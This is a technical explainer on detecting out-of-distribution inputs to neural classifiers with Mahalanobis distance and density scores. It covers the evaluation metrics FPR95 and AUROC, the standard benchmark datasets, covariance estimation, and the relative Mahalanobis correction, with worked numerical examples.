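# Detecting unfamiliar inputs by feature distance and density

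## What these detectors measure and how they are scored

Out-of-distribution detection means noticing, while a trained model is in use, that an input differs in kind from the model's training data. Developers usually train and test a model on data from a single source, so the test results hold for new data from that source but guarantee nothing about data from elsewhere. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie. The classifier should reject the picture, but an ordinary one will label it as a dish.

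A network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, birds and trucks, has ten outputs, one for each class. A final step called softmax turns these outputs into ten probabilities that add up to one. No output stands for "none of these", so the network labels a photograph of a house number as a truck, a bird or another of the ten classes, possibly with a high probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%. The top probability, called softmax confidence, still tends to be lower for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones, and it serves as the baseline for distance methods.

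A detector in effect lets a classifier answer "unknown". *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?* (Roady, Hayes and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier with K classes that returns its best class if an acceptance score is high enough, and otherwise returns class K+1, "unknown". What happens after a rejection depends on the application. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, mention calling in a person, moving to a safe state, or giving no prediction.

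### From an input to a score

A neural network processes an image in layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers. The list at a given layer is the image's feature vector, also called its representation or embedding. Detectors usually use the vector from the last layer before the output. It has 512 entries in a network used in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) and 1,024 in one that Müller and Hein examine. Each image is thus a point in a space with as many dimensions as the vector has entries.

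These detectors work in feature space rather than on raw pixels because pixel distance is a poor measure of difference in content. Shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel changes most of its pixel values, although it still shows the same thing. Conversely, some samples deviate little from the rest in pixel space but a great deal in feature space, as Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

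The detector reduces the feature vector to one number, the score, and compares it with a threshold λ. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) use a score S that increases with unfamiliarity, so the detector flags an input x if S(x) ≥ λ and accepts it if S(x) < λ. Lee and colleagues, like Müller and Hein, use the negative of a distance, so a larger score means a more familiar input and the detector rejects inputs that score below the threshold. The choice of sign does not affect the decisions, but it confuses readers who compare papers.

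Developers can set the threshold using only familiar data. They score familiar inputs held out of training and choose a cut-off that 95% of them pass. This helps because nobody can list in advance what inputs a deployed system will receive. With this cut-off, the detector flags about 5% of familiar inputs by design, but measuring how many unfamiliar inputs it misses requires testing it on some.

Many detectors have settings besides the threshold, and researchers have been less strict about how they tune them. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, held out 1,000 images from each unfamiliar dataset to tune two settings of their detector, then tested it on the rest of that dataset. Lee and colleagues tuned in much the same way in their main comparison, but also tried tuning without unfamiliar data. Zhang and colleagues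 consider results from such tuning overoptimistic, and supply separate tuning images whose classes do not occur in the test.

### Distance and density

Some detectors measure how far an input lies from the training data, others how probable a model of the training data finds it. For a Gaussian, the bell-shaped distribution of elementary statistics, the two come to the same thing. A Gaussian over feature vectors has an average μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely the data spread in each direction. Its log density at a feature vector z is

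log p(z) = −½ D²(z) + c, with D²(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

D² is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which is the squared distance from the average in units of the data's own spread. The constant c depends on Σ and the number of dimensions but is the same for every input, so sorting inputs from nearest to farthest gives the same order as sorting them from most to least dense. Any threshold on the distance corresponds exactly to a threshold on the density. In one dimension, with average 0 and standard deviation 1, the log density is 2 below its peak at the point 2 and 8 below it at the point 4. Lee and colleagues make this connection between distance and density when they introduce their distance score.

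How well distance to the average matches density depends on the shape of the data. If the training points form a ring, their average falls in the empty middle, where the true density is close to zero. A density model flexible enough to follow the ring would flag a point at that average as unfamiliar, but a detector that uses distance to the average would score it as the most familiar point possible, because its distance is zero.

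The idea of withholding predictions where density is low predates deep learning. Christopher Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994) investigated how the reliability of a network's outputs relates to the novelty of its inputs, and applied this to monitoring oil flow in pipelines. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) credits Bishop with the general proposal to fit a density model p(x) to the training inputs and make no prediction when p(x) is sufficiently low. The classifier probably saw too few examples in such a region to learn a dependable decision there.

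Smyth (1993), in *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems*, had combined a density model of the inputs with a classifier for fault monitoring, using Bayes' rule and prior estimates of how likely unknown kinds of data were. Bayes' rule also brings out an assumption in the low-density proposal. Suppose that a share π of all inputs is unfamiliar and that these have a density q(x) of their own. The odds that x is unfamiliar are then

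π q(x) / [(1 − π) p(x)].

If q(x), the density of unfamiliar inputs, is constant over the whole space, only p(x), the density of familiar inputs, varies, and low p(x) is the right criterion. If unfamiliar inputs cluster somewhere, q(x) matters too, and an input with a high p(x) may still be more likely to be unfamiliar than familiar. In practice q is unknown, so treating it as constant is a default assumption made without evidence.

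### FPR95 and AUROC

Two numbers dominate the reporting of results. Suppose a detector gives distances to ten familiar inputs and ten unfamiliar ones, as follows.

| Inputs | Distances |
|---|---|
| Familiar | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10, 13 |
| Unfamiliar | 9, 11, 12, 14, 15, 16, 17, 18, 19, 20 |

FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of the familiar ones, so lower is better. A threshold cannot accept exactly 95% of ten familiar inputs, so here it has to accept all ten, the farthest of which is at 13. It then also accepts the unfamiliar inputs at 9, 11 and 12, which makes FPR95 30%.

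AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of familiar inputs accepted against the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted as the threshold moves. Hendrycks and Gimpel use a simpler, equivalent definition, the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input gets a more familiar score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. The example has 100 such pairs. The unfamiliar input at 9 is farther out than eight of the familiar inputs, those at 11 and 12 are each farther out than nine, and the other seven are farther out than all ten. That puts 8 + 9 + 9 + 70 = 96 pairs in the right order, so the AUROC is 96%. A perfect detector reaches 100%, and guessing gives 50%.

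A detector can have an AUROC of 96% and an FPR95 of 30% because AUROC averages over all thresholds, while FPR95 uses a single threshold whose position depends on the most unusual familiar inputs. If the familiar input at 13 were at 8.5 instead, FPR95 would drop from 30% to 10%, while AUROC would rise only from 96% to 99%.

FPR stands for false positive rate, but papers differ on which inputs count as positive. In most papers a positive is a familiar input, so a false positive is an unfamiliar input that the detector accepts as familiar. Liang and colleagues define it this way, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still does. Zhang and colleagues instead treat unfamiliar inputs as positives, so their FPR at 95% is the share of familiar inputs flagged when the threshold catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. In the example, catching all ten unfamiliar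 inputs means flagging every score from 9 upwards, which includes the familiar inputs at 10 and 13. This gives an FPR of 20%, compared with 30% under Liang and colleagues' definition, while AUROC is 96% under both.

Lee and colleagues instead report the true negative rate, which is the share of unfamiliar inputs correctly rejected when 95% of the familiar ones pass. It equals 100% minus FPR95. They tested a network trained on CIFAR-10 with the house numbers as unfamiliar inputs. Softmax confidence had a true negative rate of 32.47%, so its FPR95 was about 67.5%. Many readers would consider its AUROC of 89.88% a good result, even though about two out of three house numbers were accepted as one of the ten kinds of object.

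Neither number depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, but the share of false alarms in a system in use does. If one input in a thousand is unfamiliar, a detector that catches every unfamiliar input at the 95% threshold will still flag about 50 of every 999 familiar inputs, so roughly 98% of its alarms will be false.

### New content, changed style, and degrees of difficulty

An input can be unfamiliar because its content is new, as when a classifier with no class for bicycles is shown a bicycle. This is called a semantic shift. In a covariate shift, the classes stay the same but the style, quality or setting of the input changes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night.

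Most tests concern semantic shift because, as Yang and colleagues explain, a model should make no prediction when the correct label is not on its list. Researchers disagree more about covariate shift. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry photograph of a dog as familiar because "dog" is still the right answer, and in what they call full-spectrum detection, a method is penalised for flagging it. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent axes and argues that a system used at night also needs a detector for covariate shift, since its accuracy may well fall even on categories it was trained on. Both positions are reasonable, but they require opposite behaviour on the same image. A distance or density score alone is not enough to distinguish the two shifts, because it measures how unusual an input is but not in what respect.

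Tests also differ in difficulty. Near OOD inputs closely resemble the training data and far OOD inputs clearly don't, but the boundary between them varies from paper to paper. In the first version of the OpenOOD benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), near OOD data differ from the familiar data only in content, while far OOD data also differ obviously in style. Version 1.5 sorts the test sets for CIFAR-10 by what the images show. Other photographs of objects are near, while digits, textures and scenes are far. For ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, Zhang and colleagues found no clear division by content, so they sorted the test sets by how well existing detectors did on them. Near OOD is therefore harder than far OOD on ImageNet by construction. Recent work still uses the split, including *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*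 (Genç et al., 2026).

*Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) measures difficulty more directly, by the log probability that a group of classifiers mistakes unfamiliar images for a given familiar class. Values closer to zero mean more confusion. For house numbers against the CIFAR-10 classes, the values range from −7.25 to −6.27. The paper's dividing line between near and far is −6.5, so the pair counts as partly near and partly far, while OpenOOD classifies it as far.

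How closely the unfamiliar inputs resemble the training data can affect results a lot. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a part-of-speech tagger on newspaper text and used its softmax confidence to detect words from other sources. The AUROC was 80% for tweets but only 61% for weblogs, whose style is closer to that of newspapers.

### The datasets

A few public datasets recur throughout this literature.

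- CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, 50,000 of them for training.
- CIFAR-100 has the same format and size, with 100 classes.
- SVHN, short for Street View House Numbers, consists of colour images of house-number digits, also at 32 × 32 pixels.
- MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits at 28 × 28 pixels.
- FashionMNIST copies the format of MNIST, with items of clothing in place of digits.
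- ImageNet, in the usual version called ImageNet-1K, has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.
- NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") is a set of 5,879 unfamiliar images in 64 classes for models trained on ImageNet. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, checked each image by eye, having found familiar objects in many older test sets.
- OpenOOD is a suite of such datasets, with fixed pairings of familiar and unfamiliar data and common code for running detectors on them.
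- CLINC150 is a text dataset of short requests to a virtual assistant, sorted into 150 intents, together with requests that fit none of them.

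## Mahalanobis distance to class averages

A trained classifier tends to group the images of each class into a separate cluster in feature space. Lee and colleagues (2018) used this to build a detector that computes an average for each class and scores an input by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest average. The detector uses the features of an already trained network, so it needs no retraining. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, called it the new standard for such networks.

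### The procedure

To fit the detector, a developer runs all N training images through the network and keeps the feature vector zᵢ and the class label yᵢ of each. The average of class c, which has N_c images, is

μ_c = (1/N_c) ∑ zᵢ, summed over the images with yᵢ = c.

The developer then subtracts from every feature vector the average of its own class, and computes a single covariance matrix from all the differences:

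Σ = (1/N) ∑ (zᵢ − μ_yᵢ)(zᵢ − μ_yᵢ)ᵀ, summed over all N images.

Because of the subtraction, Σ describes how features spread around their class average and ignores how far apart the classes lie. A new input with feature vector z gets the score

D²(z) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c),

and the detector flags the input if this exceeds the threshold. The minimum runs over all classes, so the class that the network itself predicts plays no part.

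Suppose a network has two features and two classes, with averages (0, 0) and (8, 0), and that Σ is diag(4, 0.25). Within each class, the standard deviation is 2 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second. The point (3, 0) has a squared distance of 3²/4 = 2.25 to the first class and 5²/4 = 6.25 to the second, so its score is the smaller of the two, 2.25. The point (0, 1.5) has a squared distance of 1.5²/0.25 = 9 to the first class and 8²/4 + 9 = 25 to the second, so its score is 9. In ordinary distance, (0, 1.5) is half as far from the first class average as (3, 0), but its score is four times as high because familiar data vary less along the second axis, which puts it three standard deviations from the average rather than 1.5.

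If each class is Gaussian, the squared distance of a familiar input to its own class average follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are features. *A Distance-based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses this to set thresholds. With two features, 95% of familiar inputs should have a squared distance below 5.99, so the detector would accept (3, 0) and flag (0, 1.5). Setting the threshold this way requires no held-out data, but its accuracy depends on the Gaussian assumption and the estimate of Σ.

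### Why softmax suggests Gaussian classes

Lee and colleagues took the idea of Gaussian classes with a shared covariance from the network's last step. In that step, the output for class c is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, w_cᵀz + b_c. Softmax then takes the exponential of each output and divides it by the sum of the exponentials.

Now suppose that the features of class c follow a Gaussian with average μ_c and covariance Σ, and that the class makes up a share β_c of the data. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class c given z is proportional to

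β_c exp(−½ (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)).

Multiplied out, the exponent is −½ zᵀΣ⁻¹z + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹z − ½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c. The term −½ zᵀΣ⁻¹z is the same for every class, so it cancels in the division. What remains is exactly a softmax, with

w_c = Σ⁻¹μ_c and b_c = −½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c + log β_c.

The quadratic terms cancel because the classes share a covariance matrix. If each class had its own Σ, these terms would differ between classes and the outputs would no longer be linear in the features.

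The distance also differs from softmax confidence because of the cancelled term. In the example, if both classes are equally common, the log odds in favour of the class at (0, 0) are 8 − 2z₁, where z₁ is the first feature. The second feature has no effect. Softmax therefore gives 99.97% confidence to both (0, 1.5) and (0, 100) but only 88% to (3, 0), even though the distance flags (0, 1.5) rather than (3, 0).

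Gaussian classes with a shared covariance thus imply a softmax, but the converse is false. A classifier learns the probability of each class given the features, which doesn't determine the density of the features. In the example, the second feature could have any distribution without changing the ideal classifier, as long as it is independent of the first feature and has the same distribution in both classes. If its values clustered at −1.5 and 1.5 instead of around zero, (0, 1.5) would be an ordinary point. Lee and colleagues wrote only that the features "might" be Gaussian.

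One test offered as evidence for Gaussian classes drops the softmax and assigns each image to the class with the nearest average. With a ResNet, a common image network, this classified 94.13% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, against 93.61% for softmax. With a larger ResNet on ImageNet, accuracy fell about two points, from 75.66% with softmax to 73.49%. The test shows that the averages are sensibly placed, but it is weak evidence that the classes are Gaussian. Comparing two classes cancels the quadratic term they share, so features with tails quite unlike a Gaussian's could also pass.

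Kamoi and Kobayashi consider it implausible that all classes share a covariance. The last step of the network compares directions, so the features of each class tend to spread outwards from the origin along their own direction, and classes that spread in different directions cannot have the same covariance. Müller and Hein checked the assumption on large ImageNet networks. It held roughly for one of them, while others had much heavier tails than a Gaussian and spreads that differed more from class to class. Relative Mahalanobis distance and scaling features to unit length are two attempts to correct the score.

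Why, then, does the distance detect anything? Kamoi and Kobayashi looked for the answer in a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers from SVHN as unfamiliar inputs. They split its 512-dimensional feature space into perpendicular directions, sorted by how much the training data vary along each. In these coordinates

D² = y₁²/λ₁ + y₂²/λ₂ + … + y₅₁₂²/λ₅₁₂,

where yⱼ is the input's deviation from the class average along direction j and λⱼ is the variance of the training data there. The nine directions with the most variance were enough to classify images with 94.1% accuracy, as good as all 512, while the other 503 managed only 20.5%. For detection it was the other way round. The 503 directions alone gave an AUROC of 94.05%, slightly above the 93.92% of the full distance, and the top nine gave 88.09%. The detector thus gets most of its power from directions that the classifier hardly uses,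 like the second feature in the example. Classes even turned out to be dispensable in this test, since distance to the average of all training data, with one overall covariance, also reached 93.92%.

### Two additions

Lee and colleagues got their best results by adding two things to the plain distance. One is a small change to the input before scoring. The detector finds the nearest class average, works out for every pixel value whether raising or lowering it would reduce the distance, and moves each value by a small amount ε in that direction:

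x̂ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ D²(x)).

The gradient ∇ₓ D² gives how fast the distance changes with each pixel value. The network then processes the changed image x̂, and the detector scores x̂ instead of the original. The change makes both familiar and unfamiliar images look more familiar, but it helps because the effect is usually larger for familiar images. *Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) credits this observation to Liang and colleagues, who had used the same method on softmax confidence. The method requires one backward pass through the network to obtain the gradient and a second forward pass.

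The other addition combines scores from several layers. Lee and colleagues took features from the end of each block of layers, not just the last. Each feature in these blocks has a value at every position on a grid across the image, so they averaged it over the grid. Each layer ℓ has its own class averages and covariance, and therefore its own score, and the final score is the weighted sum ∑ α_ℓ D²_ℓ. Earlier layers often did better than the last one, such as on TinyImageNet, a set of reduced ImageNet photographs, and on LSUN, a set of scenes.

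Lee and colleagues used the CIFAR-10 ResNet and the house numbers to measure what each part contributes. They measured true negative rates at a threshold that 95% of CIFAR-10 images pass.

| Score | True negative rate (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 32.47 | 89.88 |
| Plain distance, last layer | 54.51 | 93.92 |
| Distance with input change | 92.26 | 98.30 |
| Distance with several layers | 91.45 | 98.37 |
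| Distance with both | 96.42 | 99.14 |

The plain distance clearly beats softmax confidence, but it rejects only 55% of the house numbers, while ODIN, the detector of Liang and colleagues, rejected 86.55%. The distance beats ODIN only with at least one of the two additions, and both have settings that must be chosen.

### Tuning, and the retreat to one layer

Lee and colleagues tried eleven values between 0 and 0.2 for the noise size ε. They set the layer weights α_ℓ by training a logistic regression, a simple two-way classifier, to tell familiar from unfamiliar images by their layer scores. Both steps used 1,000 images from the familiar dataset and 1,000 from the same unfamiliar dataset used in the test, so the detector that scored 96.42% had already been tuned on images of house numbers.

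They also tuned on adversarial examples, since developers may have no such images. Adversarial examples are familiar images altered slightly to make the classifier fail, and how well they substituted for unfamiliar data varied. With the CIFAR-10 ResNet, the true negative rate fell only from 97.1% to 95.5% on TinyImageNet, but from 96.4% to 75.8% on house numbers. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the rate on house numbers fell from 91.9% to 41.9%.

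Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, objected that the outliers available for tuning may differ from those that appear in use. They proposed using three datasets, so that a detector is tested on outliers from a source it was not tuned on. Kamoi and Kobayashi ran this kind of test on the full method. With the CIFAR-100 ResNet and LSUN as the test outliers, the AUROC was 98.2% when the detector was tuned on LSUN itself, 98.4% when it was tuned on TinyImageNet, and 43.4%, which is worse than guessing, when it was tuned on house numbers. Other networks lost much less, so a developer cannot know in advance whether a given tuning set will work. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) found that the results of other detectors can also vary widely with the tuning set, especially when the detectors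 have many settings.

Hsu and colleagues chose the method's settings without using unfamiliar data. They weighted all layers equally and picked the ε that maximized the total score of familiar validation images. With DenseNet, another type of image network, the true negative rate on house numbers fell only from 90.8% to 90.6% for CIFAR-10, but from 82.5% to 43.3% for CIFAR-100.

Zhang and colleagues compared the last layer alone with the multi-layer version in OpenOOD v1.5, which has separate tuning images. With this tuning data, the extra layers lowered average AUROC on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the last layer alone had 84.20% for near OOD and 89.72% for far OOD, compared with 60.43% and 73.90% for the multi-layer version. On ImageNet, the last layer alone had 55.44% and 74.25%, compared with 49.67% and 67.52%. Using only the last layer also made the method simpler to use,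 but on these networks softmax confidence still beat both versions on both datasets, with 76.02% for near OOD and 85.23% for far OOD on ImageNet.

Most later work uses only the last layer before the output. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) and *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021) both give the need for unfamiliar tuning data as their reason. *MahaVar* (2026) still defines the method on last-layer features with one shared covariance. The detector in the public library pytorch-ood (*Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.mahalanobis*) also fits a single layer, and it offers the input change as a separate option. By contrast, *IGEOOD* (Gomes, Alberge and colleagues, 2022) combines layers using a different distance and reports results for both kinds of tuning. Its true negative rate was 11.2 points higher than Lee and colleagues' with unfamiliar tuning data, but only 2.5 points higher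 with adversarial examples. Earlier layers also helped with medical images in *OpenMIBOOD* (2025).

### Estimating the covariance

When only the last layer is used, the method has no settings to tune besides the threshold. It still has to estimate Σ, which is hard because a covariance matrix for d features contains d(d+1)/2 different numbers, about 131,000 for 512 features and 2.1 million for 2,048. D² divides by the variance in each direction, so if the estimate for some direction is a tenth of the true value, deviations in that direction count ten times too much.

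Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, demonstrated the effect with simulated data. They drew 5,000 training points and 5,000 test points from the same Gaussian in 2,000 dimensions and fitted a mean and covariance to the training points. The test points had much larger Mahalanobis distances than the training points, as theory predicts. With n training points in d dimensions, the average squared distance is exactly d for the training points but roughly d · n/(n − d) for new points from the same source, here about 3,300 instead of 2,000. A chi-squared threshold of about 2,100 would therefore flag practically every familiar input. A threshold set on the training data would do the same, so developers should use held-out data.

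Setting the threshold on held-out data puts it in the right place but doesn't restore the lost sensitivity. In the simulation, unfamiliar points stood out only when their squared distance exceeded roughly 3,800. With 20,000 training points, this fell to 2,500. Detection suffers most for near-OOD inputs, which may never be that far from the class averages.

Sharing one covariance across classes is the simplest remedy. An ImageNet class has about 1,280 training images, barely more than the 1,024 features of a typical large network. With a separate covariance for each class, new images from familiar classes would be about five times as far from the class average as training images. A shared covariance is estimated from all 1.28 million images, which almost eliminates this gap.

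But even a well-estimated covariance doesn't always improve detection. Maciejewski and colleagues compared several versions on real networks, and none was best in every test. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as unfamiliar data, the AUROC was 78.18% with a shared covariance, 85.91% with separate covariances, and 87.38% with ordinary distance, which uses no covariance. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, with house numbers as unfamiliar data, ordinary distance was the worst at 75.21%, while the shared covariance reached 81.82%.

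### Too few examples

With fewer examples than features, Σ has no inverse. The training data then have zero variance in some directions, and computing D² would require dividing by zero. A common fix is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the non-zero variances and ignores the other directions. Suppose the few training points in the two-dimensional example all lie on the horizontal axis, so the estimate of Σ is diag(4, 0). The pseudo-inverse then ignores the second feature, which is the only one in which (0, 1.5) differs from the class average, so the point scores 0 when it should score 9.

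Another fix is to add a tiny number to every variance. The pytorch-ood code adds 10⁻⁶ to each diagonal entry of the covariance matrix before inverting it. This keeps the inversion from failing, but a direction with almost no variance then gets an enormous weight. If the covariance were diag(4, 0) before adding 10⁻⁶, the point (0, 1.5) would score 2.25 million, and a familiar input only 0.01 off the axis would score 100.

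Shrinkage avoids both extremes by mixing the estimate with a round one that has the same average variance:

Σ_α = (1 − α) Σ + α (tr Σ / d) I,

where tr Σ is the sum of the variances, I is the identity matrix, and α lies between 0 and 1. Large variances come down a little and small ones go up. With α = 0.1, diag(4, 0) becomes diag(3.8, 0.2), and the two points score 2.37 and 11.25, close to the correct 2.25 and 9. The match is partly luck, because the result depends on α. The Ledoit-Wolf estimator computes α from the training data so as to minimise the expected squared error of the matrix. It requires no unfamiliar data, and recent detectors such as the one in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) use it. The matrix with the smallest error need not be the best one for detection, however.

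Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, showed how much the covariance estimate can matter. They trained a text classifier with 768 features on ROSTD, a dataset of requests to a virtual assistant, using five examples per intent, or 60 in total. When they estimated the covariance from those 60 examples and used a pseudo-inverse, the AUROC was about 85%. With the same network but a covariance computed from the full training set of some 30,000 requests, the AUROC rose to 98.92%, which shows that the lower score was due to the covariance estimate rather than the features. A developer with only 60 examples could not compute that better estimate, but shrinkage with α = 0.1 reached 94.39% from the 60 examples alone, about two thirds of the possible gain. Ledoit-Wolf did almost as well, and keeping only the diagonal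 of Σ gave 93.87%. Shrinkage no longer helped on CLINC150, which had 1,500 examples, ten for each of 150 intents.

*ReMaD* (2026) goes further and drops the directions with the least variance, keeping enough to cover 99% or 95% of the total. It argues that the dropped directions mostly contain noise, which dividing by the variance would magnify. Kamoi and Kobayashi, however, found that low-variance directions contributed most to detection on CIFAR-10. Both can be true, because a direction that is noisy with few examples may be informative with more. Dropping directions is therefore easier to defend when data are scarce.

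Unusual training examples can also distort Σ. If a few of them lie towards the unfamiliar data, they inflate the variance in that direction and make unfamiliar inputs seem closer. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) tries to correct this by adjusting the matrix. Estimators that resist outliers are not an easy substitute, because the one that Maciejewski and colleagues tried widened the gap between training and test points.

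### Cost

Fitting takes one pass through the training data and one matrix inversion. For 1,024 features and 1,000 classes, the detector stores about a million numbers for the averages and another million for Σ⁻¹, or about 8 megabytes in total. Storing a separate covariance matrix for each class would take about 4 gigabytes.

Scoring also takes little compute. A developer can factor Σ⁻¹ into AᵀA and multiply all class averages by A in advance. For each new input, the detector computes Az once and takes ordinary squared distances to the transformed averages. This takes about two million multiplications, compared with about a billion if it applied the full formula to every class. The detector doesn't need the training examples after fitting.

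## Why the Gaussian distance fails on some networks, and the corrections

The Mahalanobis distance can work well on one network and badly on another that classifies images at least as accurately. Müller and Hein give an example with ImageNet as the familiar data and NINCO as the unfamiliar data. A vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches, had an accuracy of 84.5% and an FPR95 of 31.3%. SwinV2-B, a later transformer design, was more accurate, at 87.1%, but its FPR95 was 58.2%. Attempts to explain such differences have focused on two weaknesses of the distance. It adds up many directions that may carry no information about novelty, and it depends on the length of the feature vectors.

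### Directions that carry no information

The squared distance is a sum of terms yⱼ²/λⱼ, one for each perpendicular direction. If the data are Gaussian, each term averages 1 for a familiar input, with a standard deviation of √2. A direction with a tiny variance therefore counts as much as one with a large variance, whether or not it helps detect unfamiliar inputs.

Suppose unfamiliar inputs differ from familiar ones in only one direction, where they centre on a point three standard deviations from the class average, and another 100 directions are uninformative. The 100 uninformative terms add about 100 to any input's score, with a standard deviation of √200, or about 14. The useful direction raises the average score of unfamiliar inputs by only 9, so this random variation often hides the difference. A detector using only the useful direction would have an AUROC of about 97%, but using all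 101 directions lowers it to about 67%.

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, simulated data with 1,024 features, of which only the first differed between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In that feature, the unfamiliar inputs were centred eight standard deviations from the nearest class average, which adds 64 to their squared distance. The other features together add about 1,023 for both groups, with a standard deviation of 45, so the groups overlapped and the AUROC was 83.13%.

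They found a similar pattern in a real network, a wide version of ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as near-OOD data. Unfamiliar inputs lay clearly farther out than familiar ones along the 120 directions with the most variance, but not along the rest. The distance over all directions had an AUROC of 74.91%. Using only the 76 directions with the most variance raised this to its peak of 79.72%, and adding more directions lowered it again.

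A year earlier, the low-variance directions had been more useful in Kamoi and Kobayashi's test with CIFAR-10 and house numbers. The features of house numbers spread more widely than familiar features, even in directions where familiar features hardly vary. The Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance in each direction, which magnifies the extra spread where the variance is small. The extra spread has little effect on ordinary distance to the average, whose AUROC of 89.33% was 4.6 points below the Mahalanobis distance's.

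Since the classifier hardly uses these directions, Kamoi and Kobayashi reasoned that the distance and softmax confidence draw on different information and might work better together. They tested this with a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, using LSUN scenes as outliers that were not used for tuning. ODIN, which uses softmax confidence, had an AUROC of 66.3%, a version of the distance that ignores class labels had 71.6%, and the two combined had 84.5%.

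The useful directions may depend on how unfamiliar the inputs are. House numbers are far OOD for a CIFAR-10 network, while CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are near OOD for each other and may differ mainly along directions that the network uses to tell objects apart. The useful directions also depend on the network. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, computed the distance on several pretrained transformers using only the leading directions or only the last ones. Some networks came close to their best FPR95 with a few leading directions, others needed most of them, and one ViT did best with mainly low-variance directions. So a developer without unfamiliar examples can't tell which directions to keep.

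### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Ren and colleagues proposed a correction that doesn't require choosing directions. The developer fits a second Gaussian to all training features together, ignoring the labels. It has an average μ₀ and a covariance Σ₀, and D₀² is the squared Mahalanobis distance to it. The new score is

R(z) = min over c of D_c²(z) − D₀²(z),

where D_c² is the usual squared distance to class c. This is the relative Mahalanobis distance.

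It amounts to a likelihood ratio. If p_c is the Gaussian density of class c and p₀ that of the background Gaussian, then

log p_c(z) − log p₀(z) = −½ [D_c²(z) − D₀²(z)] + constant.

The constant depends on the two covariance matrices but not on the input, so it doesn't affect the ranking. An input gets a high score if its features are improbable under every class compared with how probable they are for the training data as a whole. Ren and colleagues adapted the idea from earlier work on likelihood ratios between deep generative models.

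Uninformative directions cancel because the overall covariance is Σ₀ = Σ + B, where Σ is the shared covariance within classes and B is the covariance of the class averages. In a direction where all class averages coincide, B adds nothing, so both Gaussians have the same average and variance. The input's deviation in that direction then adds the same amount to D_c² and D₀², and the subtraction removes it.

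Suppose the example with 101 directions has two equally common classes, with averages at −3 and 3 along the useful direction and a variance of 1 within each class. The background Gaussian then has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 + 9 = 10 along that direction. An unfamiliar input at 0 scores 9 − 0 = 9, and a familiar input at 3 scores 0 − 9/10 = −0.9. The other 100 directions contribute nothing to the scores, so they no longer hide this difference. In Ren and colleagues' simulation, the relative distance separated familiar and unfamiliar inputs perfectly.

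The correction also makes the score ignore some directions. If the input at 3 were 50 standard deviations out in one of the other directions, it would still score −0.9. This can affect most of the feature space, because the averages of K classes differ in at most K − 1 directions once the features are rescaled to make Σ the identity matrix. For a CIFAR-10 network with 512 features, the relative distance therefore depends on at most nine directions. The correction may lose little useful information on near-OOD data. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, D₀² on its own had an AUROC of only 52.88%, so subtracting it removed little that would have helped detection.

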